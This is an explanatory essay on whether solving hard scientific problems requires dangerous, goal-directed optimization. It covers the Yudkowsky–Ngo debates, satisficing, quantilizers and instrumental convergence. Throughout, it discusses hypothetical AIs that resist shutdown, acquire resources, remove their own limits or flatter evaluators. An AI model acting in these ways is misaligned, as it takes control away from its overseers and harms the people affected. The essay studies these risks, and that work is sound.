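# What human scientific and engineering achievement reveals about the optimization hard problems require

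## What optimization means and why human science bears on it

In AI safety research, optimization means any process that steers toward outcomes ranking high on some measure. A chess program does this with board positions, and an engineer does it with bridge designs. Many researchers in the field think that a machine able to solve very hard problems would have to optimize strongly. They also think strong optimization is dangerous, because a machine pursuing one result has reason to take whatever helps and remove whatever stands in the way, including people. The history of science and engineering looks like a counterexample, since people eradicated smallpox and built nuclear reactors without trying to take over the world. Does that show that hard problems have safe solutions, and that a machine could find them in the same way?

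Researchers disagree sharply about how future AIs will behave. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Steven Byrnes describes one camp that expects them to be "power-seeking ruthless consequentialists" and another that points out that humans and today's language models plainly can behave otherwise. Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, expects the ruthless kind, but he grants that his own camp faces a real question about what in human brains keeps people from acting that way all the time. He is unsatisfied with the usual answers, such as that humans just aren't smart enough.

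The record of human science could count for or against either camp, depending on what kind of optimization the scientists were doing. The everyday meaning of "optimization" is too vague to determine which kind it was.

### Painting one car pink

A maximizer is an agent that keeps looking for a better outcome as long as one is possible. Suppose someone asks a maximizing AI to paint one car pink. If its score is the number of pink cars, it never has a reason to stop painting cars. The obvious fix is to cap the score at 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that a second pink car adds nothing.

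The repair fails because the AI is never completely certain that it has succeeded. The paint might flake, or the camera might be faulty. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of at least one pink car beats a plan with a 0.999 chance, and there is always another precaution to take, such as guarding the garage or adding a few thousand spare cars. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) make the same point in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their example is a system told to produce only 1,000 paperclips, which spends all its resources making sure that there really are 1,000 and that its sensors are not faulty.

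Satisficing is the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting the first option that meets a set standard, as when someone who wants a car painted takes the first decent quote. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) restates his argument that real agents satisfice because they have too little information, computing resources and time to optimize over all possible futures.

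Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, suggested building AIs that satisfice, meaning that they accept any plan that meets a set standard. But the standard doesn't limit how far a plan can exceed it. Taylor and colleagues imagine a clever system that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as is physically possible, and it would adopt that plan because it meets the standard. Bostrom acknowledges this flaw. People seldom run into this problem, probably because carrying out such an extravagant plan would exhaust them.

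The car's owner wants mild optimization, which means doing the task well enough and then stopping, without pushing the score further. A mild painter would paint the car, check it, and go home. Programmers already use crude versions of this. They stop training a model early so that it does not fit the noise in its data, and they limit how far ahead a computer opponent can search so that the human player has a chance. Taylor and colleagues treated mildness in a capable general system as an open problem. They noted that many AI systems of their day were mild only because they lacked the resources and capabilities to be anything else, and that this would be harder to rely on as systems improved. Scientists may be mild only for the same reason.

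### Goal-directed reasoning and instrumental goals

Some optimizers, but not all, use goal-directed reasoning, which means choosing actions by their predicted effects. AI safety writers often call this "consequentialism", a use unrelated to the ethical theory of that name. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of going to the airport so that you will later be in Oxford, rather than because you like airports. One way to reason like this is to start from the desired result and work backward, asking what would bring about each step, until you reach something you can do now.

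The range of domains a planner can work across matters as much as how far ahead it can look. A chess program may look very far ahead, but it considers only moves on the board. A person can see that a good move wins a game, that the game wins a tournament, that the tournament pays prize money, and that the money rents a car to drive to the supermarket for milk. Arbital calls this ability to cross from one domain to another a critical part of human intelligence. The same ability makes a planner dangerous, because its plans can include using other people's property or the people themselves.

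Natural selection optimizes without a mind, a model of the world, or any foresight. It has kept the DNA that happened to build reproducing organisms, including spiders whose webs look designed to catch prey. Its lack of foresight shows when conditions change. For example, selection did not immediately adjust when humans began to use birth control. A highly refined result doesn't prove that anyone planned it, so science as a whole may steer toward discoveries that no individual scientist was pursuing very hard.

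Goal-directed reasoning leads to the worry about power by way of instrumental goals: aims, such as resources or self-preservation, that help with almost any final goal. Taylor and colleagues summarize a 2008 argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Whatever an agent wants, it will do better if

- nobody redirects it toward other objectives,
- nobody destroys it,
- it uses its resources more efficiently,
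- it acquires more of them, and
- it improves its own thinking.

A cancer researcher has reason to want every item on the list, and a cancer-curing machine would too.

A goal can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it whatever the harm. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the claim that agents will pursue such goals from the much stronger claim that they will do so catastrophically, and concludes that the leading arguments for the stronger claim fail. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) formalizes instrumental convergence in decision theory. It finds at least some truth in the idea but perhaps not much predictive use, because it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options carries more power without knowing its final goals. The prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute power. Very few scientists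 have had that chance, so their history offers less reassurance about agents that do.

### Counting in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), proposed a way to put a number on how strongly a process has optimized. Rank all the possible outcomes from worst to best. Find the share that are at least as good as the one the process achieved. Then take the logarithm:

optimization power = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good)

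The answer is measured in bits, and each extra bit means the target was half as large. The best of 1,024 equally likely options has a share of 1/1,024, which is 10 bits because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. The second best of eight has a share of 2/8, or 2 bits. A one-in-a-million outcome is about 20 bits, and a one-in-a-trillion outcome is about 40. Yudkowsky uses logarithms because serious optimization produces results far rarer than these. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need vastly more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

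The options need not be equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) treats the share as a default probability, meaning the chance of a result this good if the agent had done nothing, or had done some standard thing. The score then depends heavily on the default. One reader commented that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so getting one scores differently in the two places, and that finding the right default is more or less the entire problem. The choice of default is just as open for a scientific discovery. A new antibiotic represents an enormous number of bits relative to random arrangements of molecules, but it might represent rather few relative to what the chemists of the time would have tried anyway.

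Bits also don't measure value. The formula uses only the ranking, so the count is the same whether the runner-up is nearly as good as the winner or far worse. Going from the top thousandth of designs to the top millionth doubles the count from about 10 bits to about 20, even when the improvement is too small for anyone to notice.

The measure also ignores how a process reaches its result. A process that tests 1,024 options one by one and keeps the best scores 10 bits, the same as one that finds the answer immediately. Readers of Yudkowsky's post complained early on that his metric ignored the number of trials. Another reader asked how it differed from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. The reply was that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, because you can buy a phone that clever engineers designed. Much of science works the same way. A biologist who orders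 an enzyme from a catalogue relies on optimization that other people have done.

Yudkowsky says that nobody will be able to calculate the figure for the vast majority of real problems, and that he means it as an ideal to measure against. The arithmetic still helps show how a discovery can take more optimization than any one person supplies. Suppose a discovery depends on twenty separate choices, and at each one a different researcher picks the best of 1,024 options. Each researcher supplies 10 bits. Probabilities multiply, so bits add, and the finished result is worth 200 bits, or one outcome in about 10⁶⁰. Real research is far messier, with false starts and choices that depend on each other, but a discovery may well take a great many bits, spread over thousands of people and many decades.

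### Amount, scope and stopping

Bits measure the amount of optimization. Whether a given amount is dangerous depends on *scope*, which is what the process is free to change while it works, and *stopping*, which is whether it stops once the task is done.

A strong chess engine optimizes its moves heavily, but it can change only the position on the board, and its task ends at checkmate. The system with the 1,000 paperclips has a modest target, but its scope is unlimited and its task has no end point. Taylor and colleagues give an example where scope almost entirely determines whether a plan is acceptable. A team asks a machine learning system for plans to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team might approve a plan to rent computers for a broad and efficient search through possible remedies, but not a plan for robotic laboratories that would run fast, efficient experiments and seriously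 harm the biosphere. Both plans could produce the same drug, and so count as the same number of bits of optimization.

AI companies already write rules about scope and stopping. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, requires an assistant working on its own to keep to an agreed "scope of autonomy". The scope covers which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, what side effects are acceptable (such as spending money or accessing data), and when it must pause and ask. Every scope must include a shutdown timer, after which the assistant does nothing until someone confirms a new scope. The assistant must not adopt self-preservation, evading shutdown or gathering computing power as goals of its own. Writing these instructions does not ensure that a model will follow them under pressure.

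Other writers would limit the amount of optimization. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) takes its name from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The paper argues that errors in training always leave some gap between the goal developers intend and the one a system acquires, and that under strong optimization this gap leads the system to pursue the wrong goal. Controls on a system's autonomy also rule out some of its highest-scoring courses of action, so optimization favors resisting the controls. Nobody can tell in advance how much optimization would lead to a loss of control, and that loss would be irreversible, so the paper calls for a principled limit on how hard general-purpose AI optimizes.

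If that argument is right, a system that optimizes hard enough for a result will also widen its own scope and resist being stopped. Human science offers its most useful evidence on this point. Researchers have produced very rare results while mostly staying within their laboratories and budgets, and most of them stop work in the evening. Perhaps, then, large amounts of optimization do not require wide scope. Or perhaps no single researcher has ever supplied enough optimization for the problem to appear, in which case a machine that did the work of thousands would be in a position no scientist has been in.

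### Why a safe system also has to be useful

An AI could be made harmless by letting it output only formal proofs, which a simple checker marks as valid or invalid and then throws away, so that people learn only that a theorem is provable. But that knowledge alone seems unlikely to cure a disease or keep somebody else from building a less confined machine. And if the restrained system costs ten times as much to do the same work, its makers will have to persuade every competitor not to use the cheaper kind.

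Attempts to take goal-directed reasoning out of AI tend to run into this. Arbital discusses "oracles", systems that only answer questions, and notes that many proposals for using them involve asking for a plan that humans then carry out. In those proposals, the machine still does the planning. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares concede that lazy people are in a sense very safe to be around, but doubt that laziness would survive in an AI pushed to the point where it could cure cancer.

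The human record could contribute to one proposal, Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer", which picks at random from, say, the top 1% of possible actions, ranked by their probability of success. That guarantees at least 6.6 bits of optimization relative to the pool it draws from, while making the system unlikely to choose the single most extreme plan. Taylor and colleagues say the difficulty is finding a pool where an average action is safe and a top-1% action still solves the problem. The things that competent researchers ordinarily do are a natural candidate, but whether that pool is good enough depends on how discoveries happen. If a cure often takes only one very good but recognizably ordinary research plan, a restrained machine could be very valuable. If it takes a thousand such plans and forty years of trying them, the machine would have to be much faster or cheaper than the people it copied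 to have an advantage over hiring them.

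## The case that hard problems need strong goal pursuit

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that anyone can build a machine that is both restrained and able to make the discoveries people want from it. They think that whatever lets a system reach a cure or an invention despite setbacks would also let it gain power.

Yudkowsky defended this view in September 2021 in two long online conversations with Richard Ngo, a more hopeful AI researcher, with Soares moderating. In the transcript, Yudkowsky asks readers not to describe anything in it as his main argument, because he was answering Ngo's particular doubts. He was also talking about extremely difficult work. His usual example was designing microscopic machines, with noticeably more skill than human engineers have, so that the first people to build a very capable AI could stop anyone else from building a dangerous one.

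### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky thinks a system trained to be good at science would also be able to gain power, much as a system trained only on red cars would be able to drive blue ones. Almost nothing about driving depends on the paint, so even if you trained the system to refuse blue cars, it would still be able to drive them. A hard problem contains many smaller problems, and he expects training to produce one general method that covers them all before it produces a separate method for each. That general method would also work on people and governments.

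His evidence comes from human evolution. Natural selection never favored people for building nuclear power plants. He supposes that it favored chipping good flint handaxes and outwitting other people, and that the same brains turned out to be capable of nuclear physics. This is good evidence that a narrow pressure can produce a general ability. But his argument requires that training an AI on science can lead to scheming, and in humans the scheming came before the science.

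Ngo similarly argued that evolution shaped human brains to seek influence in a tribe and hardly at all to do research, so it should be much easier to build an Einstein of science than an Einstein of taking over the world. Yudkowsky agreed in a broad sense, but replied that people who don't know what the two skills have in common will overestimate how far they can push one without getting the other.

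According to Yudkowsky, these systems all search for actions that will lead, in a complicated world, to a result that scores highly. Fixed rules are a poor substitute, because even a simple goal such as finding food calls for different behavior in every new place. A rulebook covering every case would be unmanageably large, but a hunter-gatherer with a goal and some ability to plan doesn't need one.

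Soares argues in his notes on the conversations that the danger lies in the plan itself. A startup plan that brings wealth and acclaim to almost anyone who follows it, whatever their rivals do, must include ways to notice and correct problems, perhaps including very good methods for finding a competitor's weak points. Such a plan would be alarming even if it had fallen out of a time machine. Soares compares it to a laser because its parts work together, as a laser's light waves move in step. A weak plan works against itself, like a trader who gives five oranges for two apples and then gives the two apples for four oranges.

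People want a plan that corrects for fog and mirrors but not for its operators' attempts to switch it off or redirect it. Soares thinks this is an unnatural request, since a shutdown interferes with the plan as any other obstacle does. He also says that the mathematics behind the comparison doesn't indicate which way the laser will point.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, based his disagreement on that gap. In Shah and Yudkowsky, he accepted that plans with very large effects require goal-directed reasoning, but he found such reasoning frightening only when aimed at a bad goal. He saw a real chance that developers would aim it well enough without much special effort. He also thought it would help if the AI only stated its plans and left people to carry them out, because they would then carry out a disastrous plan only if it were too complicated for them to see where it led. Yudkowsky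 replied that any plan powerful enough to save the world is dangerous in human hands too, and that an AI whose plans are too weak to be dangerous is practically useless.

Soares returned to the subject in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), when AI systems were still poor at long projects. He argues that long projects keep running into surprises, so only a system that keeps returning to its target will finish one. He calls this behavior "wanting", regardless of what the system feels. People wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. A system that good at removing obstacles would tend to treat an attempt to shut it down as an obstacle too.

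Soares admits that the essay is vague. One reviewer answers that a system could want both to finish its project and to act with integrity, as many people do, and that it could put integrity first when the two conflict. So Soares gives a good reason to expect any system that completes hard projects to be persistent, but he hasn't shown that persistence would override everything else the system cares about.

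### Why science would be harder to make safe than mathematics

Ngo asked whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky thought it might. He imagined aliens who promise to save the world in return for a computer-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. In that case, it would make sense to build a shallow prover that practices on its own problems, memorizes an enormous number of small proof patterns, and makes up for its lack of understanding with wide memory and deep search. He wasn't sure this would work, but nothing in his view of intelligence ruled it out.

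The concession allows for goals in mathematics. Mathematicians prove small theorems on the way to large ones, so something has to direct the search. Yudkowsky thought that a framework like AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, might direct it without ever reasoning about itself. AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain tools for computer-checked proofs, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). But Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found that proof with Claude, the company's general-purpose model, rather than with the narrow prover Yudkowsky described.

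Yudkowsky knew of no theorem whose proof would save the world, and he thought science would be much harder to make safe, for three reasons:

- **People have to judge the output.** A scientific explanation, unlike a formal proof, has to convince human readers, and if they reward a system for explanations they like, it may learn to please them instead of being right.
- **The system has to form hypotheses about the real world.** A theorem-prover may never represent the Earth at all. A scientific AI has to ask what is causing its observations, and the causes can include the laboratory, the staff and the AI itself.
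- **The system has to devise experiments.** A useful experiment is a setup whose results will differ depending on which hypothesis is true. To find one, you have to predict what your actions will cause and choose among them on that basis.

Experiments matter most to the argument because designing them is ordinary goal-directed reasoning. But that reasoning need only cover what happens on the laboratory bench.

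Ngo thought that all of this came in degrees. A file of particle collider results is very different from what a body sees and hears as it moves through the world, and an AI might do a lot of science with the file alone. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI that worked only on data it had no part in producing would be safer than one that ran experiments, though more dangerous than one that did pure mathematics. But he thought the underlying ability mattered more than how much of it a task used. If someone in the 16th century could make one mRNA vaccine, making a hundred million more would be a comparatively small step.

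Ngo suggested training an agent only on experiments that last a few hours or days, so that it loses track of its task if it runs for a month. Yudkowsky would use such limits himself, but he didn't trust them to hold. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens (word fragments), also worked on passages of about 4,000.

The two men came closest to a testable disagreement when they discussed AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It solved a major scientific problem without modeling people at all. Yudkowsky said that if designing microscopic machines took the same kind of work, the next AlphaFold could do that safely too, but he expected the design to require abstract concepts that nobody has invented yet.

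In a later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that inventing such concepts involves, among other things, throwing out the generalizations behind your earlier answers, finding new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask. He doubted that a system could do this in unfamiliar fields without noticing that the world contains humans. He would have been very surprised by a skillful scientist that has 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, though he couldn't absolutely rule it out. The strength of his argument therefore depends on how much of science resembles protein folding, which neither he nor Ngo tried to estimate.

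### The human engine

Human scientists explain their results, form hypotheses and run experiments, and hardly any of them try to seize power. Yudkowsky's answer begins by comparing intelligence to engines. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book, he and Soares explain that a rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside, but they all turn energy into motion. He wants people to think about intelligence in the same way, starting from what it does, which is steering the world toward particular outcomes.

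Yudkowsky says that if a person did impressive work and nothing alarming followed, you have to look at the human mind and its circumstances to see what kept it within bounds. He doesn't expect a more general system to have the same limits, because chance would shape it anew.

He also told Ngo that humans are "broken things", and that if a species that worked even worse could have built computers, it would have done so before humans did. On this view, people achieve things to the extent that their disorderly mix of habits and drives happens to approximate good planning. Their other traits are human peculiarities, which may include everything that makes scientists safe to have around. Ngo drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that humans are the only known planners at roughly this level, and that their goals, conformity and moral limits vary enormously with the culture that raised them. Perhaps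 such peculiarities are normal at this level, in which case early AIs would have their own, and training could influence which ones.

Yudkowsky thinks the peculiarities already begin to fade in the most capable people. His example is John von Neumann, who helped develop the theory of utility functions, which assign numbers to outcomes according to how much an agent prefers them. Von Neumann had opinions about politics as well as mathematics. But he overate and drove recklessly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he had become an efficient planner.

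Business leaders are a bigger problem for this view. Yudkowsky himself said he had trouble understanding why almost all CEOs collect their profits and go home when they could attempt something more ambitious. Running a large company takes long-range planning, skill with people, and persistence through setbacks. If anyone has the shared machinery, these people do, yet most of them prefer to avoid disruption.

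Yudkowsky is right that machines won't necessarily solve hard problems safely just because humans did. But he doesn't identify which human features keep people within bounds, so we can't use his reply to judge whether a particular AI would have them.

### Whether an AI could stay lazy

In the 2025 supplements to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against building lazy AIs as a way to avoid the possible dangers of strong goal pursuit. A man who hates work, they suggest, would probably create a servant to do all of it for him forever if he had the chance. An agent that stops when the job is done might do the same, because building a hard-working servant is one way to get the job done. A shorter supplement, *Can we just make it lazy?*, adds that a lazy AI wouldn't mind removing its own laziness if that took little effort.

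This does show that laziness alone wouldn't stop an AI from building the servant or removing its own laziness. How likely a lazy AI would be to do either depends on whether building a servant is easier than doing the task, and Yudkowsky and Soares assume that for a smart enough AI the two would be about equally easy. The servant might also have slightly different goals and cause its maker endless trouble, which is what they fear will happen to humans who build AI. A lazy AI that understood this might do the job itself.

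They also point out that the same effort achieves more as ability grows. Someone who works one hour a day and becomes 10,000 times as productive does about five years of full-time work every day. The arithmetic is sound, but greater ability also means that any given task takes less effort, so a lazy agent could stop sooner and would carry on only if it wanted something more.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that lazy people aren't necessarily easy to satisfy, and that many who claim to have no great ambitions would still ask a reliable genie to end malaria. *Can the AI be satisfied*, a companion piece, argues more generally that one open-ended desire is enough to keep an agent from being fully satisfied, however many modest desires it also has. A diver's desire for oxygen ends when there is enough of it, but the desire to make the world better may never end, and a person who has both is never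 fully satisfied.

This is mathematically correct, because if one term of a sum keeps growing with resources, the total does too, as long as the other terms don't change. But one of those other terms may be a strong dislike of stealing, so the agent can be unsatisfied and still leave other people's property alone.

Another possible way to keep desires from causing harm is to satisfy them. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, observes that almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat. Food is fairly cheap today, so hunger is compatible with being a good person. On this account, an AI's odd desires become dangerous mainly when escaping human control is the best way to satisfy them. This remedy works for desires that are easy to satisfy, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a mind with many messy goals to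 have at least one that is hard to satisfy.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect laziness to fail mainly because they consider "Push on reality in the following direction" a simpler and more stable basis for a mind's planning than an instruction to push a little, not too much, and without building anything that pushes harder. Developers could penalize an AI for overdoing things, at some cost in profit, but they predict that this would produce only a superficial fix, and they doubt it would survive once the AI began to modify itself.

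This step is mostly assertion. They call it a recurring lesson of research on the problem, and say the lazy man and the other analogies simplify a reason that is harder to convey. Yudkowsky gave Ngo one example of the experience behind this claim. A roomful of people at a workshop spent several days trying to describe a system that would let its operators shut it down, and every proposal failed. This is some evidence that restraint is hard to specify, but weaker evidence about whether training could produce it, since training may produce traits that nobody can specify, such as a sense of humor.

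Simplicity also doesn't always favor pursuing a goal without limit. A thermostat heats a room to a set temperature and stops, and *The Road to Wanting*, another of the supplements, notes that living bodies are full of similar processes. Thermostats don't predict consequences or search for actions, so Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the rule applies only to systems that plan. But natural selection is the only process known to have produced human planners, and those planners get tired and stop to sleep.

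### What this predicts about the history of science

Yudkowsky told Ngo that humans are the species that finds science barely possible, because science would have started sooner if less intelligence had been enough. He wouldn't be surprised if a civilization whose members all had IQs 30 points lower never got much further than people have now. Ngo suspected that civilization was what humans could only just manage, since tinkering will produce a better plow but not the theory of relativity.

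Yudkowsky also expects discoveries to be very unevenly distributed. He describes science as taking some very shallow steps, many medium ones and an occasional very deep one, and failing if any of these is missing. He thinks the real method passes from mentor to student in a few lineages. If he is right, universities without those lineages should be able to produce many papers without making much progress.

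Yudkowsky also expects theory to come before working machines. When Ngo suggested that early engine builders hadn't needed deep principles, Yudkowsky replied that steam engines didn't work until people had the mathematics of heat. But Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, about half a century before Joseph Black measured latent heat and more than a century before Sadi Carnot founded the theory of heat engines. Tinkerers had already made an engine worth buying, though measurements of heat later helped James Watt build a much better one.

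The most important prediction here is about how discoverers think. Ngo said that discovery might be effortful and goal-directed throughout, or might come from flashes of insight that have little to do with pursuing results in the world. Yudkowsky said that only the first was true. He argued that insights come to people who are already looking in the right sort of place, and that even someone who works by pure intuition relies on intuition trained by past successes and failures.

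That answer makes the view hard to test. A scientist who planned every step would support it, but so would one who wandered into a discovery, because the discovery could be credited to well-trained intuition. Ngo later complained that Yudkowsky's idea of goal-directed reasoning wasn't defined well enough to yield predictions, and he asked for some Yudkowsky had made in advance. Yudkowsky answered that Ngo was asking for the wrong kind of evidence. He thinks his idea is closer to probability theory, which nobody expects to lead to the discovery of a planet, than to Newton's theory of gravity, which did.

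This view leads to two predictions that could prove false. First, the biggest achievements should show persistence somewhere, whether in a person, a team or an institution. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, also from the book's supplements, accepts that some people laze around or give up at the first setback, but treats dogged pursuit as incredibly important for reaching hard objectives. Second, if science and gaining power rely on the same underlying abilities, great scientists should be unusually good at winning money, allies and influence when they try. A long list of great discoverers who tried hard and were hopeless at it would suggest that the two skills are much less alike than driving a red car and driving a blue one.

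## The case that bounded, curious minds are enough

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, expects that an AI can be skilled at science without being equally skilled at gaining power. He accepts that hard problems call for some planning, and he thinks it would be very difficult to align an arbitrarily capable AI, but he hopes that skill at science will come first. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, he suggested that people might build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less "agentic", by which he roughly means having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them for a long time. These AIs could do a great deal of science, including research on making later AIs safe, before anyone built one that could take over.

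### What evolution trained people for

Ngo argues from evolution that matching Einstein at physics should be easier for a machine than matching the best human at seizing power. Many of our ancestors left more children by winning allies and status, but none did by understanding magnetism. Politics is therefore close to what human brains evolved to do, and physics is far from it.

Ngo gives three reasons why humans are so agentic. They evolved in bodies that had to survive harsh environments, and they lived in groups that rewarded people for seeking power. They also face a "genomic bottleneck". Children don't inherit what their parents know, so each one has to learn about the world again, which favors a general ability to cope with new situations. Yudkowsky agrees about the bottleneck, and that humans evolved while spending their days surviving rather than solving math problems. He disagrees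 about how far the difference would carry over to machines, because he thinks science and takeover use the same cognitive abilities.

Yudkowsky warned that ignorance makes the two skills look easier to separate than they are. Ngo answered that ignorance can also make people lump different skills together. Yudkowsky agreed and gave an example. Someone who had never heard of eyes and ears, or of the brain regions that serve them, would be more likely to assume that any mind that could see could also hear. So ignorance about how minds work doesn't support either man's view.

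Ngo's written case from September 2021 starts with chess. People once considered it the pinnacle of human reasoning, and then an algorithm that was useless for almost anything else mastered it. Ngo expected the pattern to continue through theorem-proving, programming and many types of scientific research.

The obvious counterexample is the human species, which went from stone tools to spacecraft with one kind of brain. Ngo doubts that this took a new kind of thinking, because human brains are so similar to those of chimpanzees and the two lineages split fairly recently. He credits bigger brains, small changes in motivation and attention (such as the way infants focus on language and copy others), and growing up in a rich culture. He predicts that chimps with the same small changes, raised in the same culture, could hold jobs, mostly in manual labor. The evidence is thin. A few families have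 raised chimps, including a chimp called Washoe, and Ngo finds the results moderately impressive but probably biased toward positive findings.

Ngo then imagines a species only as intelligent as chimps but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimps are to physical survival, and claims it would be better at science than humans are. In his analogy, an AI trained only to answer questions would find acting in the world about as hard as chimps find science. Beth Barnes, another AI researcher, didn't find this intuitive. She thought that predicting the world and influencing it have much more in common than getting by in a chimp society and doing science do. Barnes seems right, since anyone who can predict what each of ten actions would lead to needs to do little more to choose one. Ngo calls the imaginary species a weird thought experiment that may not add much.

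The stronger part of Ngo's argument is that human scientists are a poor guide to the minimum agency science requires, because evolution would have made humans agentic anyway. But this is reassuring only if training doesn't make AI agentic too. In 2021, Ngo thought catastrophe was most likely to come from "open-ended" training, which rewards an AI for achieving long-term goals in rich environments, and he thought such a disaster was a long way off. He was less worried about training on bounded tasks. AI companies now train their models to act as agents on increasingly long tasks, so his argument fits today's systems less well than those of 2021.

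### Insight as pattern recognition

Ngo told Yudkowsky that an agent can have "a little bit" of the ability to reason about how to cause things, and that training data might determine how much. His evidence was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do a range of reasoning tasks but barely pursued goals. He said he would have been significantly less optimistic if researchers had needed to train such models to act in complex environments before they could reason this way.

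Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had only memorized a huge number of shallow patterns. Ngo replied that memorizing and understanding lie on a spectrum, because a system that keeps absorbing patterns eventually has to find what they have in common. He admitted he came to this view after seeing the GPT models, which makes their success weaker evidence for it.

Ngo applied the same idea to great scientists in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. Einstein used thought experiments, and mathematicians picture numbers as objects that interact. Ngo regards both as types of pattern recognition that carry a structure from one domain to another. If he is right, some of the most valuable work in science requires very little steering of the outside world.

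But Ngo also told Filan that explicit reasoning has to come on top of pattern recognition, and Einstein's career shows how much reasoning that can involve. He realized in 1907 that a falling man doesn't feel his own weight, and he took until 1915 to turn the thought into the equations of general relativity. The idea may have come from pattern recognition, but the next eight years took persistence. Ngo's argument depends on the fact that Einstein didn't need much power over anyone to do this work.

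### From chess to the galaxy

Raemon's forum post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022) drew out the clearest version of Ngo's challenge. It retells an argument from a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. If all possible plans for curing cancer were ranked by how likely they are to work, most of those near the top would involve acquiring resources, because resources help with almost everything. Most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, because human values are complicated and few plans happen to fit them. The danger therefore comes from the search for a strong plan, even if the machine only writes the plan down.

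Ngo commented that you could replace "cure cancer" with any of these:

1. win a chess game against a grandmaster
2. write a poem as good as Shakespeare's
3. solve the Riemann hypothesis
4. found a billion-dollar company
5. cure cancer
6. found a ten-trillion-dollar company
7. take over the USA
8. solve the alignment problem
9. take over the galaxy

The argument has the same form for every task, but it clearly fails for chess, since programs beat grandmasters without acquiring anything. Ngo thought it very likely failed for the poem too, and guessed that it failed for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to accept it for conquering the galaxy. Anyone who applies the argument to cancer therefore has to explain why curing it is more like conquering the galaxy than winning at chess. Showing that people need a lot of agency to cure cancer isn't enough, because people are bad at many kinds of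 abstract thinking and a less agentic machine might be better at them.

He also found it suspicious that Yudkowsky's line seemed to fall between Einstein and everyone else. Yudkowsky usually treats the gap between a village idiot and Einstein as tiny on the scale of possible minds, but in 2021 he told Ngo that this was one of the very rare cases where the gap made a structural difference.

A commenter, DaemonicSigil, proposed that the safety of giving an AI a task depends on how easy the task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, while starting a company is both hard and entangled with the world. Ngo asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. DaemonicSigil conceded that nobody knows the threshold, and that a special-purpose program might make a billion dollars by trading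 stocks. But DaemonicSigil argued that an AI running a company that sells a real product against established competitors has to outwit people, and that outwitting its creators isn't a big step further.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued that chess programs behave well because their programmers can describe every possible move and confine the program to those moves. If you told a person to win at chess by any means, they would get a copy of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, rather than study the game. If they had to beat an even stronger program, they would acquire resources. Mowshowitz suggested asking whether it is easier to solve a problem directly with what you have or to gain power first. Someone who already has enough power will just solve the problem, but he thought people mostly don't have enough for anything really worth doing.

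Ngo agreed with nearly all of this but said it answered a different question. A very intelligent and very agentic AI would do undesirable things when given almost any task, so its behavior reveals little about which tasks require such an AI. He wanted to know how agentic the *first* AI able to do each task would be. Humans took over the world before solving the Riemann hypothesis because human intelligence is better suited to building civilizations than to mathematics. He hoped the reverse would be true of AIs. Another commenter, MichaelStJules, pointed out that people may have conquered the world first only because few of them cared about the hypothesis.

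The computer-checked proof that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 came before any takeover, as Ngo had hoped. But it doesn't settle the disagreement, because Yudkowsky had written in 2021 that he was "pretty fine" with something proving the hypothesis before the world ended. Ngo also accepts that his reasoning has a limit, because at some point a system will be so capable that it could easily take over even if that is what it does worst.

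Garrett Baker gave the most useful answer about where danger begins. He thought a system is safe if its designers can fully state what they want within the world it can model, or if they can check that its actions won't do terrible harm. Chess easily meets this standard. Cancer might too, he said, if a specialized system could solve it in a simple enough setting. This criterion supports much of Ngo's position because it hardly depends on difficulty, so even a very hard problem can be safe to solve if the system only has to model a small enough world.

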